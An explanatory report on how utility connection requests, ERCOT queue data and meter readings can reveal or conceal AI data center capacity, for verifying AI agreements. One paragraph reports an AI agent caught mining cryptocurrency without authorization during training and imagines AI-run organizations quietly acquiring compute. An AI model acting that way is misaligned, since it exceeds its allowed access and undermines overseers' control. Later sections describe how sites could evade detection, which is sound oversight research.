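# What Electricity Connection Records Reveal About Who Is Building AI Computing Capacity

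## How data centers get power, and who finds out

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that run around the clock. An AI data center holds thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of specialized chips, and the largest need as much electricity as a city. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers worldwide. Their combined capacity, including cooling, is 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

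In the United States, the builder of a data center usually has to ask an electric utility for a connection. That request leads to records at a county, a utility, a grid operator and a state commission. Each learns something about where the site is, how big it will be, who owns it or who will use it, but may not learn all four, and the public often learns much less.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the meter

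Power is the rate of electricity use at one moment, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, according to *Measuring electricity* from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). Energy is power multiplied by time. In EIA's example, a generator that runs at one megawatt for an hour produces one megawatt-hour (MWh).

A hypothetical 300 MW data center running at full capacity would use 300 MWh every hour, or about 2.6 million MWh a year. The average American household uses about 10.5 MWh a year, according to EIA's *Energy use in homes*, so the data center would use as much electricity as about 250,000 homes. Real sites idle and stop for maintenance, and Epoch AI puts their average draw at 60 to 80% of capacity. At that level, the data center would use as much as 150,000 to 200,000 homes.

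Grid planners would give a much smaller number. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which operates the grid in most of the state, estimates that 75 MW can power 18,750 homes during its peak hours (ERCOT, 2026). At that rate, 300 MW would power only 75,000 homes. The numbers differ because household demand varies far more than a data center's. ERCOT's figure implies about 4 kilowatts per home at peak, while the national household average over a whole year is about 1.2 kilowatts.

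Peak demand, the highest draw in a given period, matters because a grid operator has to keep supply and demand in balance continuously. Lines and power plants must be big enough for the hour of highest demand in the year. So a developer requests a connection in megawatts, and megawatt-hours appear only later, on the bill.

That bill is based on readings from a meter, which usually sits where the power line reaches the customer's building. Many utilities now use smart meters that transmit readings in real time. A reading shows how much power the whole data center is taking from the grid. It doesn't show whether that power runs chips that train an AI model or chips that serve video, and it excludes any power that the site generates and uses on its own side of the meter.

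### Utilities, grid operators and the Texas exception

A utility delivers electricity over local wires to homes and businesses. In most places it also sells them the power, though in the competitive parts of Texas separate retailers do. A grid operator runs a whole region's high-voltage transmission system and the wholesale market where utilities buy electricity from power plants.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity sales and six regional grid operators, including PJM, which covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. State and local regulators oversee retail sales, according to FERC's *RTO in America*. A data center that buys power from a utility for its own use is a retail customer, no matter how large it is, so FERC has no authority over that purchase.

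Federal regulators have less control over electricity in most of Texas. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave Washington authority over interstate electricity sales, and Texas eventually set up its own grid to avoid that oversight, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Texas Energy Tour*. The transmission grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is entirely within the state and is not synchronized with neighboring grids, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) does not treat power sales there as interstate commerce. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) and the state legislature oversee ERCOT instead.

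The exemption from federal wholesale rules covers only ERCOT, which carries about 90 percent of the state's electrical load. Those rules apply to the rest. FERC also regulates the reliability of the bulk power system nationwide, including in Texas, as the Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future* points out. A separate body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, develops and monitors the reliability standards.

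### From land purchase to first power

The imaginary 300 MW site is on ranchland in Texas, inside the ERCOT region. The state is a natural choice because Epoch AI covers 14 large AI sites there, twice as many as in Ohio or Virginia.

The developer buys the land, perhaps through a company that exists only for this project. The county clerk records the deed, and anyone can look up the parcel and the buyer's name, but the deed doesn't give the number of megawatts. In many states local governments also handle siting and permits, according to NASEO, the association of state energy officials, so county staff may see building plans before anyone else.

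The utility gets that number. At 300 MW the site is a large load under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law on large electricity users, which sets the threshold at 75 MW of peak demand unless the PUCT chooses a lower one. The developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, make a financial commitment toward new transmission equipment, and show that it controls the land through ownership, a lease or some other legal interest. By then the utility knows the location, the size and the customer of record, which is the legal entity that signs the request. The statute does not require that entity to tell the utility whose work will run on the chips.

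The grid operator studies the request next, because a 300 MW load can overload lines many miles away. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it. In June 2026 it won approval to study them in batches. A developer starting now would have missed the first batch, and ERCOT plans to take applications for the next one from summer 2027. Applicants in the first batch filed their technical documents by July 2026 and are due to hear in spring 2027 how much power the grid can supply them. They must then post financial security and prove site control, and the final transmission plan is due that fall. ERCOT publishes the plan, so an outsider can see which parts of the grid need upgrades, but it is harder to work out which customer caused them.

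The PUCT writes the rules for connecting large loads, and on September 18, 2026 it voted to adopt new standards without a non-refundable fee that was in an earlier draft, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The commission might normally learn little about a particular site, but on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center that wanted to join the grid, and halted approvals until they finished, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The queue of requests then stood at 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to pause data center permits, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*.

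Federal agencies learn the least from this paper trail. FERC has no authority over the sale of power to the site. If the developer had chosen Ohio, FERC would at least oversee the grid operator and its rules. FERC's role may grow, because in October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed it to consider reforms to how loads above 20 MW connect to the interstate transmission system.

Finally, the utility energizes the site and starts metering its power use. Demand rises in stages as the operator installs more chips. The utility can now compare the site's actual demand, which doesn't appear in deeds or press releases, with the 300 MW on the application.

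Estimating a data center's power takes outsiders a lot of work, although the utility already has the figure on file. Epoch AI's researchers told 404 Media, for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that they use satellite images to count the cooling units and the fans on each unit, then estimate power from those counts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists news reports, permits and company disclosures as sources.

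### Hidden compute

Hidden compute is computing capacity whose existence, size or end user is unknown to the public, the government or both. The end user is the organization whose work runs on the chips. It may be neither the customer of record nor the owner of the building.

It can be unclear who uses a data center even when its location is public. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is close in size to the imaginary one. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW for the computers alone, and cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50%. The location is public and Google owns the chips, but Epoch AI lists the user as Google DeepMind and marks that entry "speculative".

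The gaps are larger worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, reviews Epoch AI's figures on the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but it had identified the buildings that house only 15%. That share is low partly because Epoch AI searched only for large, visible sites. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

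Neighbors want to know how a data center will affect their electricity and water. Governments and rival companies want to know who is ahead, since what an AI developer can train and run depends partly on how much computing it has. If countries ever agree to limit AI development, a company or state that broke the agreement would do so with undeclared capacity. Official accounts are not a reliable guide. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists found no comprehensive public database of data center locations. It also found inconsistencies between announcements and satellite pictures for two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

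A stranger possibility is an organization that AI systems largely run themselves, though the evidence for this is limited. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba caught an AI agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorization during training. Axios adds that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy, where they can set up businesses, draft contracts and exchange funds. This incident is far less ambitious than ordering a substation. But an AI-run organization that wanted its own large site would need a great deal of electricity, and to a utility it might look like any other company that can sign a contract and pay its bills.

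Researchers on AI agreements have for some years proposed monitoring power use. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), note that the energy a data center consumes is directly related to the number of calculations it performs. They suggest that an inspecting country could obtain grid data through espionage or place devices that measure grid activity. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 MW, which is hard to hide on a public grid. They also propose monitoring off-grid generation, and warn that a state might power a secret site with something like an aircraft carrier's reactor.

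The weakness of the method is that different activities can use electricity in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten write that an analyst would search utility records for a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines have that profile too, and some American ones reach 500 MW, so a steady 300 MW load in Texas could well be a bitcoin mine. Telecom exchanges, cold stores and factories that run continuously also have it.

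Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that. An inspector could check that many. But a 100 kW site is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Chips also do more computing per watt each year. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of about 1.6 times a year, at which rate the same 10 MW would do roughly four times as much computing after three years.

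Power records are therefore most useful for drawing up a list of suspects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, which include ways to check such a list: inspections, documents from suppliers of data center equipment, and satellite or aerial images. A foreign government can buy satellite images without asking anyone, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would need the utility's cooperation to monitor power.

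### Three tests for an electricity record

Whether a given rule or filing helps to find hidden compute depends on three questions.

1. Coverage: does the rule apply to the site at all?
2. Identity: does the record name the party behind the site, and is that party the end user or only the customer of record?
3. Visibility: can anyone outside the utility and the authorities see the answer?

The imaginary 300 MW data center easily passes the coverage test in Texas. A 70 MW site would fail under the default threshold, although it is seven times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get difficult. To identify who is behind the 300 MW site, the records provide the name of a legal entity, which readers may not recognize.

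Disclosure means giving information to a utility or an authority, though people often take it to mean making the information public. Senate Bill 6 requires companies to disclose a good deal but requires very little of it to be published. ERCOT can see whatever the utility collects under the standards, for use in transmission planning, but any customer-specific information it obtains this way is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A developer can therefore comply in full while the neighbors know only that someone bought the land.

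Disclosure also does not guarantee that the authorities are well informed. In February 2026, eight months after the legislature passed the bill, ERCOT told the PUCT that gathering information from the large loads in its own queue was a priority for the year, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Wants Better Information, Clarity from Large Loads*.

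## How much computing a megawatt figure implies

A connection request gives a site's size in megawatts. To turn that into computing, start with the number of chips the power could run:

N = (P × f) / (PUE × w)

N is the number of AI chips, and P is the peak demand in the request. The factor f is the share of P that the site actually draws. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is total site power divided by the power used by the computing equipment. The rest of the site's power goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The power per chip is w, which includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and the network.

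### Values for the inputs

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) gives the H100's maximum rating as 700 watts and cites tests on H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Each server holds eight chips, so each chip accounts for about 1.28 kilowatts. In Epoch AI's model, switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14%, which brings w to about 1.45 kilowatts. The examples below round this up to 1.5 kilowatts.

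Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere. These are peak ratios, which suit a connection request because it is also for peak demand. Annual averages are lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an average of 1.14 for specialized AI sites in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all American data centers.

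Setting f to 1 gives the number of chips the site could run at once if it used all the power requested. Many sites never use that much, because developers often request more capacity than they build. A lower f also suits an estimate of work done over a year, since chips are sometimes idle.

A shortcut is to multiply the power of the AI chips alone by a single ratio, which Epoch AI calculates as 2.44 for a site with Nvidia GB200 servers. Applying that ratio to the H100, an earlier product, gives 1.7 kilowatts of site power per chip, close to the 1.8 kilowatts from a PUE of 1.2 and a w of 1.5.

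### A site just under the Texas threshold

For a site just below 75 MW, with f at 1, dividing 75,000 kilowatts by 1.8 gives about 42,000 H100s.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. In training it achieves only part of that, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of the 16-bit rate, 42,000 chips running for 90 days perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

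A builder in 2026 would probably buy newer chips. NVIDIA puts 40,000 of its Rubin chips in a 100 MW "AI factory", and rates each at 4 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit. If the 100 MW covers the whole site, 75 MW would run 30,000 Rubins. If it covers only the computing equipment, 75 MW would run 25,000 at a PUE of 1.2. The table assumes that the 100 MW covers the whole site, and uses 40% utilization throughout.

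| Peak demand | H100s | Operations in 90 days (16-bit) | Rubins | Operations in 90 days (16-bit) | Operations in 90 days (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 14,000 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| 75 MW | 42,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 30,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 1 GW | 556,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 400,000 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The 8-bit column matters because, as far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. It is less certain that a run can sustain 40% of such a high peak. At 20%, the figures in that column would halve.

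### How far the estimate can be off

At 75 MW, lowering f to 0.6, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for average draw, cuts the H100 count from 42,000 to 25,000. Changing only the PUE gives 36,000 chips at 1.4 and 46,000 at 1.09. Applying Epoch AI's GB200 overheads to the H100's 700 watts lowers w to 1.22 kilowatts and raises the count to 51,000. Combining the least and most favorable inputs gives a range of 21,000 to 56,000 chips.

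Manufacturers' ratings also overstate how much power servers draw. Vercellino and colleagues measured H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies and used the results to simulate whole sites. With every server busy, a site for training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) peaked at 73% of its rated power, and a site serving users peaked at 80%. An operator who trusted those margins could install 25 to 37% more servers behind the same connection. That would be risky at a site built for one large training run, because they cite earlier measurements in cloud data centers where training left only about 3% of headroom, compared with 21% for serving.

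The choice of chip matters more than all of this. Replacing H100s with Rubins at the same site multiplies the computing by about 3 in 16-bit arithmetic and by 6 in 8-bit. A 75 MW request could therefore mean anything from 7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, on H100s with the least favorable inputs, to 1.6 × 10^27 on heavily used Rubins.

Estimates for real sites fall inside that range. Epoch AI expresses computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak 8-bit performance. A site full of H100s has about 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment at a w of 1.5, and a site full of Rubins has at least 3,500. Epoch AI's figures give about 790 for Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana and 1,240 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to rise from 840 to 2,290 by the third quarter of 2028. This is only a partial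 check, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its power with much the same formula.

Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of computing-equipment power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A utility's records would remove most of that error, but not the larger uncertainty about the chips.

### Frontier models and the legal threshold

Training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The largest training run with a known estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so larger runs have probably happened since. The 75 MW site would need almost a year to match Grok 4's training run with H100s at 16-bit precision, but only four weeks with Rubins at 8-bit.

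California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To perform that many operations in 90 days, a site needs about 58 MW of H100s. With Rubins, it needs 20 MW at 16-bit precision or about 5 MW at 8-bit. Even at half the assumed 8-bit utilization, 10 MW would be enough. A site could therefore train a model covered by California's law while being far too small to count as a large load in Texas or under the 20 MW federal proposal.

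A newcomer with 10 MW would need more than three months to build a frontier model, because these figures cover only the final training run. Ostrovsky reports that the final run takes less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models, so a developer starting from scratch would need at least four times the computing of the final run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more in total.

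### What the megawatts are for

The formula assumes that the site is full of AI chips. A request for 75 MW could equally be for an ordinary cloud data center or a bitcoin mine, in which case N would be meaningless.

Even a confirmed AI site may have little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about another third, but much of it ran recommendation systems or served Google's cloud customers.

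An analyst also can't tell from a peak demand figure whether a site is training models or serving users, or whether it is running one job on 40,000 chips or a thousand jobs on 40 chips each. To tell, the analyst would need to know how the load changes over time.

### Daily and weekly patterns

Grid engineers expect electricity demand to be steady for training and to rise and fall with user activity for serving. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training's hourly demand to that of a large, fairly steady industrial load, and describes daily and weekly swings in demand for serving. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses profiles in which average demand is 98.7% of the peak for training and 92.3% for serving. The profiles come from a load-shape tool, so they reflect planners' assumptions.

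The simulations by Vercellino and colleagues are less encouraging. They combined the laboratory's power measurements with job records from Shanghai AI Lab to simulate a 10 MW training site, and with Microsoft Azure traffic to simulate a 1 MW serving site. Load at the serving site rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m., and was lower on weekends. The training site also had a daily pattern, because its researchers submitted more jobs after 8 a.m. With 60% of servers busy on average, peak demand was 1.54 times the average at the training site and 1.52 times at the serving site. With 80% busy, the ratios were 1.24 and 1.21.

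The daily pattern faded at both sites as the servers filled up, so a flat load is evidence that a site is busy but only weak evidence of what it is doing. The simulated training site ran thousands of small jobs a day. A single training run lasting months would produce a flatter load, but an overloaded serving site's load could be nearly as flat.

### Patterns within a second

More frequent power measurements look more promising for telling training from serving. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, and power drops by around 30% during each exchange. Serving doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them.

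Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. It cuts a power recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each one. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame while drifting slowly. It allows for drift because one slow chip holds up all the others, which makes the rhythm of a real run wander. In simulated five-minute recordings, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% at a moderate drift.

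The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A utility that keeps only hourly or quarter-hourly readings therefore couldn't use the method, even with years of data.

The recordings came from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet tried the detector on a real site. The team developed the part of the model that describes serving and has not checked it against measurements. Tests on hardware provide some support. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on up to 64 H100s, they saw power fluctuations that were consistent with synchronized steps and grew as they added servers.

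Other activities can set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues list servers that only process prompts, large batches of offline requests, and a chip's own power controller, which produced a similar rhythm on an Nvidia A100. Permitted fine-tuning also produces such a rhythm, and the rhythm doesn't indicate the size of a run. A detection would be a good reason to inspect a site, but it wouldn't prove that anyone was training a frontier model there.

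### Why a fixed threshold lets more through each year

AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At the largest sites, record power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that record computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing per megawatt has therefore risen by about 43% a year, which is consistent with the hardware rate.

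If computing per megawatt grows 40% a year, a 75 MW site built three years later would do 2.7 times as much computing, and one built five years later would do 5.4 times as much. To keep covering sites with the same computing power, Texas would have to lower its threshold to 27 MW after three years and 14 MW after five.

The share of the world's computing at sites above 75 MW would stay the same if every site became more efficient at the same rate, and the growth of the largest sites pushes it up. The current share is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%, and says that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Outsiders would learn the most from utility records on these smaller sites, but the Texas threshold excludes most of the range below 100 MW.

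Frontier training is growing much faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* reports that the largest run now draws over 100 MW. A single 75 MW site is therefore falling further behind the frontier, even as it passes 10^26 operations more easily. The 75 MW threshold will probably still cover the largest runs as long as each takes place at a single site, but it is much less suited to enforcing a law with a fixed limit on operations.

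### Splitting the work between sites

A developer could also spread the work over several sites, each below the threshold. This has little downside for serving users, because requests are independent of one another. Many experiments are small enough to fit in one site anyway.

A single large training run is harder to split between sites, because they have to keep exchanging results. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and each update takes 16 bits per parameter. Each exchange sends 16 trillion bits in each direction, which takes 1.6 seconds over a very fast link of 10 trillion bits a second. If the chips calculate for one second between exchanges and can't work while they wait, they are idle about 60% of the time. If they calculate for 10 seconds, they are idle about 14% of the time. But the longer interval means processing more data before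 each update, and beyond a certain point this makes the model learn less from each operation.

Developers may split training runs across sites anyway, to find enough power. In a 2025 Epoch AI report, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov sketched a 10 GW run over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart, though they expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The dozen sites would average more than 800 MW, far above any threshold discussed here. Keeping every site below 75 MW would take 14 sites for a 1 GW run and 134 for a 10 GW run, each with its own land, substation and connection request.

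## What utility queues record and what the public sees

A connection request may contain little information at first. For many projects in its queue, ERCOT knows only how many megawatts the developer wants, when, and roughly where, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Some requests don't even have a confirmed grid connection point. The record becomes more detailed as the project advances, but the public sees little of it except as part of a regional total.

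### From inquiry to operation

The developer of the imaginary 300 MW site first asks the utility whether it could supply that much power. Texas may count the project from then on, because state law requires utilities to report every sizable project in their pipelines, even those a developer has only discussed with them, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT says Texas demand could quadruple but cautions forecast may be inflated*.

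A screening study then gives an early look at whether the nearby grid could handle the project, and the developer pays the $100,000 fee. The utility also gives ERCOT the basic facts. In *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, Billo (2026), ERCOT's vice president for interconnection, showed its board a mock-up of the status reports that ERCOT planned to give utilities. Each row lists a request number, the utility, the owner, the megawatts and how ERCOT is likely to treat the project. The invented owners include "Big Data" and "Project 1".

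The full study is more demanding. ERCOT's planning guide (2026) lists three analyses under the procedure used until July 2026. Engineers check whether the new load would overload lines, whether protective equipment could handle a short circuit, and whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. For the stability analysis, the developer supplies a dynamic model, which simulates how the site's demand would react to the disturbance. Developers find these models hard to get right, and of the 290 that ERCOT (2026) had reviewed by August 2026, about 18% were acceptable on first review.

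The developer then posts financial security, pays for its direct connection and signs an agreement with the utility. Security can be cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guaranty from a parent company with an investment-grade credit rating. A guaranty can tie an unfamiliar customer of record to a well-known company, but the utility only has to tell ERCOT that it has the security.

ERCOT includes the project in a quarterly study of grid stability before it approves the site to energize. Meter readings begin once the site is running.

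| Stage | What the file gains | Who has it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Megawatts, timing, rough location | Utility | Part of the demand forecast |
| Screening study | Customer of record, site | Utility and ERCOT | Total with no studies submitted |
| Full study | Connection point, dynamic model, yearly demand, upgrades needed | Utility and ERCOT | Totals under review and with studies approved |
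| Security and agreement | Bank or guarantor, proof of site control, signed contract | Utility; ERCOT gets confirmation and some documents | Total that has met the agreement requirements |
| Approval to energize | Approved megawatts, date | Utility and ERCOT | Total approved |
| Operation | Metered demand | Utility and ERCOT | Sum of the sites' peaks |

### Generators by name, data centers by the gigawatt

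At the end of June 2026, ERCOT had 1,949 active requests from power plants and batteries, totaling 463 GW. It also had about 474 GW of requests from large loads, according to *ERCOT Update* by its chief executive, Vegas (2026). The two queues are almost the same size, but anyone can look through the generator requests one by one. ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026) lists Quantum Solar at 321.66 MW, with its in-service date and the utility that connects it. The list doesn't name owners, but readers can often start looking for them with the project name.

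Others can build on such lists. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026) counts 37 new projects totaling 17.6 GW in the two weeks to July 10, with most of that capacity from gas plants in Texas. Counting new data centers this way would be much harder because, as Latitude Media points out, requests from electricity users have no standard transparency requirements.

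ERCOT publishes charts of its large-load queue by size, utility, region, project type and date. In ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the chart by utility merges any category with fewer than five customers into "Other" to protect customer data. This hides the cases in which a total would reveal an individual project, such as a small rural cooperative with one very large new customer.

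Transmission plans reveal more. The monthly report that lists Quantum Solar also includes a $492 million "Medina County Large Load Additions Project". From this entry, an outsider can tell that someone wants a great deal of power just west of San Antonio, but not who wants it or why. Sometimes the title also reveals the type of business, as in the "Nueces Green Ammonia Load Interconnection Project".

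### How the Texas queue reached 474 GW

The early totals below come from ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2023) and ERCOT (2025). The November 2025 figure is from Latitude Media, and the rest are from Billo, New Project Media, ERCOT and Vegas.

| Date | Large loads in the queue | Share from data centers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 17 GW | – |
| April 2023 | 40 GW | – |
| December 2024 | 63 GW | – |
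| April 2025 | 137 GW | – |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | 77% |
| March 2026 | 410 GW | 88% |
| May 2026 | 438 GW | nearly 90% |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | about 90% |

The June total, which the governor cited when he ordered his audit in August, is 24 times the combined capacity of the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide.

Much of the growth came in a single burst. In March 2026 ERCOT was still processing 137 new requests totaling about 140 GW, or roughly a gigawatt each. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump past 410 GW to requests from one utility, Oncor. The curve therefore partly reflects when utilities submitted their requests.

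Very little of this capacity is running. In March 2026, large loads with approval to energize totaled 9,042 MW, and ERCOT observed 3,883 MW of demand from them, the sum of each site's peak that month. (ERCOT's slide dates the second figure to March 2025, evidently a misprint, because ERCOT's report from the following month puts March 2025 below 3,691 MW.) In April 2025, approved loads totaled 6,779 MW and observed demand was 3,691 MW. Over those 11 months, the queue tripled while observed demand grew by 5%.

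In its April report, ERCOT (2026) gives a higher figure of 5.9 GW for sites in operation. The figure is higher because it adds up the highest demand each site has ever reached, not because demand suddenly increased. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that another 3.2 GW had approval but was not yet operating. All of these figures include bitcoin mines and factories, so the AI share is smaller.

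The next sites to start up are easier to count. In August, 17 data centers and crypto mines had completed every step except ERCOT's final approval, which was on hold because of the audit. Their combined demand is expected to reach 6.6 GW within five years. ERCOT listed another 23 large loads, totaling 8.8 GW, that might start in the first half of 2027. These 40 projects make up about 3% of the June queue.

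### Why requests outrun construction

Many of the rest are probably speculative requests, which duplicate a request made elsewhere or are for projects that may never be built. Requests have been cheap to make because a $100,000 study fee is trivial for a company planning a data center of several hundred megawatts, and a place in the queue may be valuable when power is scarce. ERCOT's old process suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 and 198 more in the first three months of 2026.

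A company can also apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. If it wants one 300 MW data center and asks three utilities, their queues grow by a combined 900 MW. Latitude Media reports that industry experts suspect large AI companies of doing this, but it gives no count of duplicates. Texas now requires developers to disclose similar requests within the state, though a company could still apply in Texas and Ohio at once.

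Other developers secure land and power before they have a customer, then look for a company to lease the site. Some will succeed, so a request without a tenant may still be genuine. But several developers may be competing for the same tenant, whose future demand would then appear in the queue several times, even if no developer had filed twice.

ERCOT's April report classed 321 GW of the 446 GW then in the queue, or 72%, as having no studies submitted. That is not the same as the speculative share. Billo told ERCOT's board that some projects were stuck in utilities' backlogs. The category also includes capacity that ERCOT studied and declined to approve, which may belong to a serious developer who picked a bad spot on the grid.

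### Batch Zero

ERCOT's first group study of large loads, Batch Zero, is partly meant to separate serious projects from the rest. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved it on June 18, 2026, the same day federal regulators told most other grid operators to write new rules for large loads.

A new project needed a qualifying study from the old process and a dynamic model by July 10. ERCOT then sorts eligible projects into base loads, which keep the capacity allocated in earlier work, and studied loads, which share what the grid can still supply. Each studied load may get all of its request, part of it, or nothing until a later batch.

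Sites already running count as base load. An unbuilt site can count too if its developer swears that it has ordered any equipment that takes 18 months or longer to arrive and has told the utility to go ahead with the connection. The developer must use the power itself or have a contract of at least five years with a customer who will. It must also control the land, pay for its direct connection and post security for upgrades to the wider grid. Another route involves local permits and signed construction contracts.

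The default security is $50,000 per megawatt. For the 300 MW site, that comes to $15 million, or 150 times the minimum study fee. The amount can differ if earlier studies estimated the cost of upgrades. A base load may post no security if its studies found that no upgrades were needed.

The customer requirement does not necessarily identify the end user of the compute. The developer swears to the utility that a contract exists, and the utility tells ERCOT that the developer has done so. ERCOT may never learn the customer's name unless it asks for the contract. Even then, the customer is whoever takes electricity at the site, which could be a cloud company that rents the chips to someone else.

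On July 28, by Vegas's preliminary count, 326 projects totaling about 205 GW were eligible. Another 315 had no qualifying study and 47 had no dynamic model. Those 362 projects accounted for 294 GW, or 59% of the capacity. (The full count comes to 498 GW, so the queue had apparently grown again since June.)

Technical requirements alone had excluded more than half of the queue, at least until the next batch. The remaining 205 GW was still 2.4 times the highest demand ERCOT has served. That total will probably shrink further, because ERCOT had not yet reviewed the rest of the developers' application materials. The effect of requiring developers to post security is less clear so far. Of 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules, nine concerned the deadline for posting security, and one was for a full exemption from posting it.

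By September 3, ERCOT had sent utilities the conditional results for their own projects, according to its public notice *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). The notice doesn't list the projects. The results are conditional partly because ERCOT still has to verify developers' sworn statements.

Batch Zero doesn't cover sites below 75 MW. In April, ERCOT also knew of 157 data centers and crypto mines between 25 and 75 MW, with a combined 8.8 GW. That is almost as much as the total for all large loads with approval to energize in March. These smaller sites start up under their utilities' own procedures, and ERCOT's audit pause didn't apply to them.

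### Forecasts and statements to investors

Requests also feed into forecasts of electricity demand, which speculative requests can badly distort. In April 2026, ERCOT forecast that peak demand would reach 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record. Large load projects accounted for over 250 GW of that, ABC13 reports. Without the projects in utilities' pipelines, the forecast for 2032 was about 111 GW, according to Energy Central. ERCOT told the PUCT that it didn't trust the higher figure.

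One remedy is to scale down new requests based on the share of earlier projects that started up as expected. Data Center Frontier reports that ERCOT considered this for data centers and similar loads but recommended counting the projects that qualify for Batch Zero instead. That rule is easier to apply, but the forecast would still be far too high if the rule counted all 205 GW from the July list at full size.

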